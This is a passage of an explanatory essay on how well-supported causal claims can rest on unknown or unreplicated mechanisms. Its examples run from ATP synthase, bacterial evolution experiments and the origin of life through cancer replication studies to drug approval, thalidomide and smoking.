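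The American biochemist Paul Boyer had been developing an account of this kind since the early 1970s. He proposed that the enzyme needs energy mainly to release finished ATP, not to join ADP and phosphate. His evidence came from labelled oxygen atoms, which continued to pass between water and phosphate on the enzyme after an uncoupler had stopped net production of ATP. This suggested that the enzyme was still forming and splitting ATP but could not release it.

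In the mechanism Boyer eventually described, the enzyme has three active sites, each at a different stage of the same cycle. One holds ADP and phosphate loosely, another binds them so tightly that they form ATP, and the third opens and releases ATP made earlier. Protons flowing through the membrane turn a central shaft inside the ring of sites. The shaft changes the shape of each site in succession, so one full turn produces three molecules of ATP.

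In 1994 John Walker's group in Cambridge published a detailed structure of the part of the cow-heart enzyme that contains these sites. The three sites had different shapes. One contained a compound resembling ATP, one contained ADP and one was empty, as expected from Boyer's account. An asymmetrical shaft ran through the middle. The structure was strong evidence for the mechanism, but a still image could not show that the shaft turned.

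In 1997 a Japanese team led by Masasuke Yoshida and Kazuhiko Kinosita observed the rotation directly. They fixed this part of the enzyme to a glass surface and attached a fluorescent protein filament, long enough to see under a microscope, to the shaft. When they added ATP, the filament rotated in one direction. The enzyme was running in reverse, breaking down ATP to turn the shaft, but it clearly worked as a rotary machine. Boyer and Walker shared half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

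These discoveries replaced Mitchell's account of the enzyme without undermining his account of the gradient. Racker and Stoeckenius had shown that a gradient could drive the enzyme, and their result did not depend on how the enzyme worked inside. Some researchers still want to revise other parts of the theory. *An update of the chemiosmotic theory as suggested by possible proton currents*, for example, considers whether protons travel within the membrane.

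A causal claim can therefore be well supported while its underlying mechanism is unknown, but it can support only predictions that don't depend on that mechanism. In 1978 a biochemist could confidently predict that a substance that made the inner membrane leak protons would stop mitochondria from making ATP. To predict which change to the enzyme would jam it, the biochemist would have needed to know that the enzyme had a shaft.

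## Steps not reproduced in the laboratory: evolution, the origin of life and cancer biology

Biochemists tested the missing step in ATP production by assembling a small working system from purified parts. Other sciences depend on causal accounts that include steps nobody has reproduced.

"Unreplicated" can mean that nobody has been able to rerun a step, often because it happened long ago and took a very long time. For example, no laboratory has turned a fish into a land animal. The word can also mean that others repeated a group's experiment and did not get the reported result. A failed replication weakens evidence that people were already relying on, whereas a step that nobody has rerun leaves a gap in an account that the rest of the evidence may still support well.

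### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain. Every day, his group moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings). Every 500 generations the group froze a sample, which it could later thaw and grow again.

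The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one population began to use it. None of the other eleven populations had done so after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) tested two explanations for the delay in this population. The ability to use citrate might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might need earlier mutations that this population happened to have collected. If a single rare mutation was enough, bacteria thawed from any date should be equally likely to produce citrate users. If earlier mutations mattered, bacteria from later dates should be more likely to produce them.

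The researchers replayed evolution from 270 clones, each descended from a single bacterium. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, reported that 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reported no such mutants among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations.

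Those failures are informative because they limit how often the mutation can occur. If each of N cells has a small probability μ of becoming a citrate user, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−μN). This falls to 5 per cent when μN is about 3, so for the original strain:

μ ≈ 3 / (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³

The 2012 paper gives an upper limit of roughly one mutation in 2.8 trillion cell divisions. At any higher rate, the researchers would very probably have found at least one mutant.

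Blount and colleagues also sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and found what had changed. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a duplicated stretch of DNA had placed one copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The researchers inserted the switch in front of the gene in a late clone that could not use citrate, and the clone gained a weak ability to do so. When they supplied many copies of the gene with its new switch, the clone grew about as well as citrate users from generation 33,000. The original strain grew poorly on citrate when given the same copies, so earlier mutations must have helped.

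Biologists have since worked out part of what those earlier mutations did. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes evidence that the population had first adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product that other bacteria released. This changed the bacteria's metabolism so that taking in citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one mutation that helped bacteria grow on acetate and later helped save the first, weak citrate users from extinction. In 2018, Leon and colleagues still described the full set of preparatory events as unknown. Even for one trait in one flask with a frozen record, the causal account is therefore still a mechanism sketch, although a very detailed one.

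### The same ability within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the idea that citrate use was hard to evolve. They gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or added just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Lenski's original strain produced mutants too, within 63 days. The genomes of four mutants had the same class of changes as those in Lenski's population, and bacteria without the transporter gene never produced a mutant. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

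One of their liquids matched Lenski's, but they moved the bacteria to fresh liquid every week instead of every day. The longer interval probably explains much of the difference. In the 2012 study, the clone with a single inserted switch did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. Daily transfers give such a bacterium new glucose long before it can benefit much from citrate, while weekly transfers leave it several days to grow as its neighbours starve.

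Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that *E. coli* can quickly evolve the ability to use citrate, without thousands of generations of preparation. But they did not refute the finding that history mattered in Lenski's experiment, because that finding came from replays that compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. Van Hofwegen's colleagues Minnich and Hovde acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment in another 20 years. Anyone who claims that a step "cannot be reproduced" therefore needs to specify the conditions under which people have tried.

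Even a successful replay does not establish what happened the first time. Van Hofwegen and colleagues note that in some of the Lenski group's replays, the transporter gene was switched on in a different way, by a mobile piece of DNA that landed in front of it. The trait can therefore evolve by more than one route, and only the frozen samples show which one the original population took.

### Rebuilding ancient proteins

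Biologists can infer some of the proteins of animals that lived 450 million years ago, even without frozen samples. Joseph Thornton's group does this with hormone receptors, proteins that respond to a hormone by switching genes on. In humans, the glucocorticoid receptor responds to the stress hormone cortisol. The mineralocorticoid receptor responds to aldosterone, which controls the balance of salts, and less strongly to cortisol. According to *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function* (Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton, 2011), both receptors come from a single gene that was duplicated roughly 450 million years ago, and the glucocorticoid receptor has changed more since.

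To rebuild the ancestral receptor, researchers compare the sequences of its descendants in many living species and arrange the species in a family tree. For each position in the protein, they calculate which amino acid the ancestor most probably had. If nearly every descendant has leucine at a position, the ancestor probably did too. They then make DNA that encodes the inferred sequence, put it into living cells and measure how the protein responds to different hormones. The rebuilt receptor responded to both aldosterone and cortisol.

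A comparison of the two human receptors had suggested that two mutations were largely responsible for the glucocorticoid receptor's preference for cortisol. But *Collective Dynamics Differentiates Functional Divergence in Protein Evolution* reports that when researchers swapped the amino acids at those two sites between the receptors, neither could bind hormones. Someone who tested only modern proteins might have concluded that no evolutionary path through working proteins connected the two receptors.

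Thornton's group introduced the two mutations into the rebuilt ancestral receptor. One mutation alone almost destroyed the receptor's response to every hormone tested. With only the other mutation, the receptor still responded well to a related hormone, and adding the mutation that was harmful alone then made it prefer cortisol. At least one order of mutations therefore passed through a working intermediate. The group also found permissive mutations, which have little effect themselves but allow the protein to tolerate later changes that would otherwise disable it.

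The sequence of a rebuilt protein is still a statistical inference, and other sequences may be nearly as probable. Living species provide a partial check. *Novel Evolution of Mineralocorticoid Receptor in Humans* notes that the lamprey, a jawless fish, has a receptor that descends from the same ancestral type and also responds to aldosterone. Eick, Colucci and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Minimal Specificity and Promiscuity in Steroid Hormone Receptors*, have since rebuilt the earliest ancestors of the wider receptor family. These experiments show what a protein could do in a cell, but not whether a particular mutation helped the animal that carried it.

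### The demand that every step be shown

Michael Behe, an American biochemist and supporter of intelligent design, argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that natural selection cannot explain some systems in cells. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several parts and stops working when any one is removed. His best-known example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives some bacteria through water. Natural selection favours changes that are useful now, so Behe argued that it could not assemble such a system, whose parts would be useless until the last one arrived. He complained that biologists had not published detailed, testable pathways for such systems. Testifying in a 2005 Pennsylvania court case about teaching intelligent design, he said he would want to see every mutation, its selective value and the size of the population in which it arose.

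The creationist organisation Reasons to Believe made a related argument in *Inability to Repeat the Past Dooms Evolution* (2008), which treated experimental support for historical contingency as a problem for evolution. But a process can depend on its history and still have happened. The citrate replays measured this dependence by showing that only later clones evolved the ability to use citrate.

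The usual reply to the demand for every step is that common descent, the claim that living species share ancestors, does not rest on any one pathway. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24. If they share an ancestor, two ancestral chromosomes probably fused in the human line. Human chromosome 2 matches two ape chromosomes placed end to end. It has the remains of chromosome tips at the join and traces of a second centromere, the region by which a cell pulls its chromosomes apart. Biologists can assess this evidence without knowing how the flagellum evolved. The fossil record and the distribution of species provide other kinds of evidence.

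This reply works against people who reject evolution altogether. It does not fully answer Behe, who accepts common descent but disputes that mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of cells. He is right that an evolutionary story without evidence is only a how-possibly explanation. The inference that no pathway exists because nobody has found one is much weaker, since most intermediate forms have left no trace. The parts of a system can also have had other functions before they came together, and a part that was once only helpful can later become essential.

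The work on citrate and hormone receptors is directly relevant to this dispute because, in both cases, mutations that did not themselves produce the new ability made it possible for later ones to do so. These are small changes, though, and a flagellum has dozens of parts. Biologists who explain the flagellum in the same way are making an inference, supported by similarities between its parts and proteins with other functions. A missing step should lower confidence in a particular history of the flagellum much more than in natural selection generally, and it hardly affects the case for common descent. Similarly, a geologist can know from scratched rock and stranded boulders that a glacier crossed a valley without knowing where its edge lay each year.

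### Making the ingredients of life

Evolution by natural selection requires something that copies itself with occasional errors, so it cannot explain how the first such thing arose. Chemists have separately reproduced several possible steps in the origin of life, but nobody has made a living cell from simple chemicals.

In 1953 Stanley Miller, a student at the University of Chicago, sealed water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen in a glass apparatus and passed electric sparks through the gases for a week. The water then contained several amino acids, the units of proteins. Miller showed that ordinary chemical reactions can produce some of the ingredients of life. Many geochemists now think that the early atmosphere consisted mainly of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, a mixture that yields far fewer amino acids in such experiments, so it is less clear how much this process contributed to the supply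 of amino acids on the early Earth.

Many researchers suspect that RNA came before DNA and proteins, because RNA can both store information and speed up chemical reactions. This idea is called the RNA world. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, each made of a sugar, a phosphate and a base. Chemists had long struggled to join the sugar to some of the bases under conditions that might have existed before life. In 2009 Matthew Powner, Béatrice Gerland and John Sutherland made two of the four nucleotides without this step, by building the sugar and base together from smaller molecules. They chose the ingredients and the order in which to add them, whereas a pond on the early Earth would have contained many other substances that could interfere.

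Other chemists have joined nucleotides into short chains on clay surfaces and in ice. It is harder to find a chain that can copy itself from such materials without proteins.

### RNA that copies RNA

A ribozyme is an RNA molecule that speeds up a reaction. For decades, the ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 nucleotides long, which made them unlikely to form by chance and hard to copy. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* describes one from 2013 that could make an RNA chain longer than itself, but only on certain templates, and it could not copy its own sequence. Later ribozymes copied other short RNAs repeatedly.

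Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, looked for a much smaller ribozyme. They started with about 12 trillion random RNA sequences, selected those that could join pieces of RNA along a template, and repeated the selection over 18 rounds with added mutations. A shortened version of the result, QT45, has 45 nucleotides. It builds RNA from ready-made groups of three nucleotides in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C.

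Copying an RNA strand takes two steps, first making a complementary strand and then using that strand as the template for a new copy of the original. QT45 can do both, in separate reactions. It made its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible triplets, with a yield of 0.24 per cent after 72 days. It also made a copy of itself from a supplied complement, with a yield of 0.17 per cent, but for this step the researchers had to limit the mixture to the correct triplets and one six-nucleotide piece. Without that piece, the ribozyme stuck to its own template and blocked the copying.

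These yields are far too low for self-sustaining replication. Under the team's standard conditions, half of the QT45 molecules break down in about 117 days, so about a third would break down in 72 days. The copying reactions used much less magnesium, which may slow the decay, but a gain of 0.2 per cent would still probably not replace the losses.

Accuracy is a problem too. QT45 copied 94.1 per cent of nucleotides correctly when it made its complement. Of the full-length copies, 10.9 per cent were perfect, compared with about 6 per cent (0.941⁴⁵) expected if errors were independent. In the researchers' model, working ribozymes would make up less than 0.5 per cent of the population at this accuracy. They would make up about 12 per cent at 97.4 per cent accuracy, which another ribozyme has achieved.

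In 2025, *Roles of dimeric intermediates in RNA-catalyzed rolling circle synthesis* called sustained RNA self-copying a cornerstone of the RNA world that "remains to be demonstrated". QT45 brings it closer but does not yet demonstrate it. Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues (2026) show in *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex* that a larger ribozyme holds its template and building blocks in an arrangement very similar to that of the proteins that copy genetic material in modern cells.

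The lack of success so far is weak evidence that RNA could not have done this. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 40 nucleotides, and Gianni and colleagues began with roughly one in every 100 billion. They still found three unrelated ribozymes with some copying ability, which suggests that such molecules are less rare than researchers had assumed.

Proposals for the whole pathway are nevertheless how-possibly explanations. Few rocks survive from the period when life began, and no one has found a trace of the first self-copying molecules. Chemists therefore have to choose conditions that seem plausible, and different choices lead to different pathways. If a laboratory turned simple chemicals into a living cell, researchers would know that life can begin that way, but they would need other evidence to show that it did begin that way.

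### Repeating experiments on cancer

Cancer biologists can repeat each other's experiments, but until recently they seldom did so systematically. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had reported that they could confirm only 25 and 11 per cent, respectively, of the promising findings they tried to repeat. They released very little information about the studies that failed, so other researchers could not tell why.

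The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was an open attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Other scientists reviewed each experimental plan before independent laboratories carried it out. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project completed only 50 of the experiments, from 23 papers. Many of the original papers did not give enough detail. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were publicly available for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

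The 50 completed experiments measured 158 effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours. To compare different kinds of effect, the researchers divided the difference between two groups by how much individual results typically vary:

effect size = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

For positive effects reported with numerical results, the median size was 2.96 in the original papers and 0.43 in the replications, a reduction of 85 per cent. If untreated tumours averaged 500 cubic millimetres, with a standard deviation of 100, an effect of 2.96 would reduce the average to 204, while one of 0.43 would reduce it only to 457.

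Whether a replication succeeded depends on the standard used. Of the originally positive effects, 79 per cent went in the same direction when retested, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Of those with numerical results, 43 per cent were statistically significant in the same direction, whereas the researchers would have expected about 87 per cent if the original results were accurate. Counting both positive and null findings, 46 per cent succeeded on at least three of five standards.

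Small samples can produce this kind of shrinkage without any misconduct. The original positive effects were based on a median of eight samples. With four in each group, a difference usually has to exceed about 1.7 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If a drug's true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in its favour will exaggerate it more than threefold. If journals mostly publish significant results, the literature will include these exaggerated estimates and omit the more accurate ones.

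### What a failed replication shows

A single failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false. The new experiment may have contained a mistake or been too small to detect a weaker effect. Both results may also be correct, if the effect depends on some difference between the laboratories that nobody thought important. Errington and colleagues warn, however, that such a difference is easy to suggest and still has to be tested. Otherwise, defenders of a claim can explain away any failure, much as some biochemists kept finding reasons why nobody could isolate the supposed intermediate in ATP production.

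Even a successful replication can mislead, because repeating an experiment exactly also repeats any flaw in its design. Errington and colleagues write that after dozens of replications they can claim definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings.

The project's results also can't be applied directly to all cancer research, because it chose prominent papers and completed about a quarter of its planned experiments. Nobody knows whether the unfinished ones would have done better or worse. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early research to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas worth trying in patients. They agree that this test currently passes many findings that others cannot reproduce, but say that judging its performance requires more information. A stricter test would pass fewer false findings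 but could also reject treatments that work.

The damage a failed replication does to a wider causal account depends on the other evidence for that account. Biologists have many reasons to think that cancer develops when mutations disrupt the control of cell growth. Some inherited mutations greatly raise the risk of cancer, tumours from different patients often have mutations in the same genes, and drugs that block the mutant proteins can shrink some tumours. A failure to replicate one experiment on one gene would hardly change this account.

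A proposed treatment is much more vulnerable to a single error, because it may depend on every claim in a short chain. For example, a tumour may need a particular protein, a compound may block that protein, and blocking it may shrink tumours in mice. If each claim independently had a 46 per cent chance of holding up, all three would hold only about 10 per cent of the time. The 46 per cent figure is the project's success rate, not the probability that any given claim is true, but the arithmetic shows why a plausible chain of uncertain results can be a poor basis for a trial.

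Research on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, shows the danger of relying on such results. According to Errington and colleagues, an institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had reported benefits, and found that none worked. Eight of those drugs also failed in clinical trials that cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients.

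## Medical treatments adopted before their mechanism was known

A new drug can reach patients in the United States without anyone knowing how it works. Its manufacturer must show that it works, usually by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who do not. Doctors have used some treatments for decades before scientists could explain them, and have harmed patients with others whose mechanism they thought they understood.

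### What the law requires

Under the U.S. Code (2020), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse to approve a drug for sale if it lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. This means "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. Congress introduced this definition in *Public Law 87-781* (1962). The company must also test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods, but neither requirement mentions the drug's mechanism.

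Controlled trials can show that a drug works without explaining how. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, their purpose is to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences, such as spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to the drug and others to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody has thought of, so the drug is the likely cause of any clear difference in their outcomes.

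The rule on drug labels, section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), requires each label to have a "Mechanism of action" subsection. This subsection summarises what scientists have established about how the drug acts in humans, from single receptors up to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". The eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, has a similar rule for older drugs. Doctors are entitled to know that the mechanism is unknown, but this does not keep the drug off the market.

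A known mechanism can still help a company's case for approval. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with "confirmatory evidence". Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm, and listed "mechanistic science" among the kinds of evidence that could support it. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

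The FDA published draft guidance on the change in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the trial must be more persuasive when the confirmatory evidence is weaker or more indirect. The statistical threshold for success should also depend on how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial. At the usual threshold, about 2.5 per cent of useless drugs will pass a trial by chance. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and the trials detect 90 of those. About 22 of the 900 useless drugs will also pass, so roughly one success in five will be false. If only 20 of the 1,000 drugs work, more than half of the successes will be false. Good evidence of a mechanism can therefore make a positive trial more believable, provided that drugs with such evidence are more likely to work.

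Mechanisms matter most to the FDA when a trial is impossible, as with genetic conditions that affect only a handful of people. In February 2026, the agency proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for these conditions. A company would have to identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop a therapy that directly targets the underlying biology, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) describes a further draft, from October. A company with an approved gene-editing product could in most cases add new variants of it using laboratory data alone, but only if scientists understand well how those data relate to safety and effectiveness in patients. Otherwise, the FDA would expect clinical data.

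### Aspirin, lithium and anaesthetics

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and for seventy years nobody knew how it relieved pain. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane reported that aspirin and two similar drugs stopped preparations of guinea-pig lung from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Biochemists later found that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that starts prostaglandin production.

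People could treat headaches with aspirin without knowing this, but the discovery explained other effects of the drug. Prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, which is why aspirin can cause ulcers. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, need the same enzyme and cannot replace it, so a small dose reduces clotting for days. In a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988, 9.4 per cent of those given low-dose aspirin for a month died of heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks, compared with 11.8 per cent of those not given it.

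Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, still has no agreed mechanism. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave it to ten patients with mania in 1949, after noticing that it made guinea pigs placid. He had been looking for a toxin in the urine of manic patients, but his theory proved wrong, and the guinea pigs may simply have been ill. Controlled trials later confirmed that the drug worked. Lithium inhibits several enzymes, including one that recycles the signalling molecule inositol and another, GSK-3, that regulates many other proteins. Researchers have not established which of these effects, if any, steadies a patient's mood, and American labels for lithium list the mechanism as unknown.

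Lithium is also dangerous, because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. Doctors manage this by measuring its concentration in the blood. They aim for roughly 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre in long-term treatment, and poisoning becomes a serious risk above about 1.5. They also know that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a patient who becomes dehydrated or takes certain diuretics will retain more of it. Knowing this small part of the mechanism does more to prevent deaths than knowing how lithium affects mood would.

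The American dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether as a general anaesthetic in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton separately found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the more potent it is, and many researchers concluded that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that a wide range of anaesthetics inhibit a purified firefly enzyme that contains no fat, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Binding to greasy pockets in proteins could therefore explain the olive-oil pattern equally well.

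Researchers have since identified some of those proteins. Propofol and etomidate strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. Both drugs lost much of their effect in mice with a single amino acid changed in one type of GABA receptor. Ketamine mainly blocks a different receptor, and inhaled anaesthetics act on several proteins at once. Researchers still disagree about how much each protein contributes and how these changes in nerve cells produce unconsciousness. The account is a mechanism sketch, with much more detail about the molecules than about the steps leading to unconsciousness.

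Anaesthetists can work safely with this partial explanation because they watch each patient continuously, can adjust the dose within minutes, and use drugs that wear off. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and found that anaesthesia contributed to about one death per 1,560 patients. For 1999 to 2005, Guohua Li and colleagues estimated about eight anaesthesia-related deaths per million surgical patients in American hospitals. The two studies defined these deaths differently, but the improvement is clearly large. Anaesthetists achieved it mainly through better monitors, drugs and training rather than through an explanation of unconsciousness.

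### Smoking and lung cancer

By the 1950s, several large studies had found that smokers were far more likely than non-smokers to develop lung cancer. But doctors could not run a trial that assigned people to smoke for thirty years, and the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might cause both a desire to smoke and a tendency to develop the disease.

Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered him in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a hidden factor multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by R. If a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, then smokers' risk compared with non-smokers' is:

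relative risk = (1 + (R − 1)p₁) / (1 + (R − 1)p₀)

If 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the factor, and it multiplies risk by 20, the relative risk is 12.4/4.8, or about 2.6. A larger multiplier raises this figure, but never above 3, the ratio of 60 to 20. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to account for the difference. Nobody had found a gene like this. The factor would also have to explain why risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and was lower among people who had given up.

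The evidence about the mechanism was much weaker. Tobacco tar caused tumours when researchers painted it on the skin of mice, but they had not managed to produce similar lung cancers in animals that inhaled smoke. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to run some of the main studies of smoking, discussed how much this kind of gap should matter in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. He set out nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal:

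- how strong it is
- whether different studies find it
- whether it is specific to one disease
- whether the cause comes first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether the link is biologically plausible
- whether it fits what is known about the disease
- whether experiments support it
- whether there are similar cases

Hill thought plausibility was helpful but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because "what is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". He also thought some actions need stronger evidence than others. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, he said, but he would want very strong evidence before telling people to give up smoking.

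Direct molecular evidence came much later. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues treated human cells with a substance the body makes from benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke. They mapped where it attached to P53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. It attached most strongly at three places where lung tumours often have mutations. This would have been weak evidence on its own, since two of the three are also common sites of mutation in other cancers, but together with the population studies it filled in a step between smoke and tumours.

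The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Waiting for Denissenko's result would have delayed that conclusion by 32 years. A long study of British doctors later found that people who stopped smoking at 50 gained about six years of life.

### A drug that did what its designers expected

After a heart attack, people often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, usually from a fast, chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, which an extra beat can trigger. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so in the 1980s many doctors expected them to save lives.

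The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. The researchers assigned patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in 1991, grouping resuscitated cardiac arrests with deaths from irregular rhythms.

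| Cause of death or arrest | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated, probably because both block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical impulse. In damaged muscle, a slow impulse can travel round a scar and repeatedly re-enter tissue that has already recovered, producing the rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent.

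Doctors were right that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they had not tested whether this would prevent deaths or accounted for the drugs' other effect on the same hearts. Extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In its 2026 draft, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints such as survival where possible and requires a scientific justification for any surrogate, as Arnold & Porter explains.

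### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug seemed exceptionally safe because even huge doses did not kill rodents. At the time, companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals, and regulators did not require them to.

Thalidomide caused severe damage in more than 10,000 children, who were often born with shortened or missing limbs. In late 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia separately connected the injuries to the drug, and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it in West Germany that November. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, considered the evidence for its safety inadequate and held up the application.

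The disaster prompted Congress to pass the 1962 law, but requiring proof of effectiveness would not have prevented it, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Evidence about the drug's effects in pregnant women was missing. Tests on pregnant mice might have been falsely reassuring, because mice, unlike rabbits, are largely resistant to its effect on limbs.

Takumi Ito and colleagues identified thalidomide's main target, a protein called cereblon, in 2010. In 2018 two research groups reported that thalidomide makes cereblon mark another protein, SALL4, for destruction. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have limb defects similar to those caused by thalidomide. In mice, small differences in these proteins protect SALL4, which helps explain why mice poorly predicted the drug's effects in humans.

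Requiring a known mechanism would have prevented the thalidomide disaster, but it would also have kept aspirin off the market until at least 1971 and would still exclude lithium. Testing the drug on several species of pregnant animal, or keeping it away from pregnant women, would have been a far less restrictive precaution. The FDA chose the second option in 1998, when it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy and required pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could conceive. The drug's target was still unknown at the time, and researchers found it 12 years later.

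### What monitoring after approval adds

Even a good trial will usually miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of harming none of them. If a million people then take the drug after approval, about 100 will be seriously harmed. Doctors and patients can report suspected reactions, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires labels to list these separately from reactions seen in trials. If later experience shows that a drug is unsafe for its approved use, the U.S. Code requires the government to withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing. The government can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent danger to public health.

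Reports of individual cases are best at revealing harms that are rare among people who haven't taken the drug. Lenz and McBride noticed thalidomide's effects partly because babies with missing limbs were so unusual. The deaths caused by encainide and flecainide were far harder to notice, because sudden death was already common among heart patients and a doctor who lost one would naturally blame the disease. Only a comparison with similar patients who had not taken the drugs could reveal the extra deaths.

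Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, had the same problem. Its designers built on Vane's discovery, aiming to block the form of the enzyme involved in inflammation while sparing the form that protects the stomach, and the drug did cause fewer ulcers. But blood vessels use the blocked form to make a substance that discourages clots. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with an older painkiller, naproxen, and the manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen was protecting patients. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval, because of a trial testing whether it prevented bowel growths. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo.

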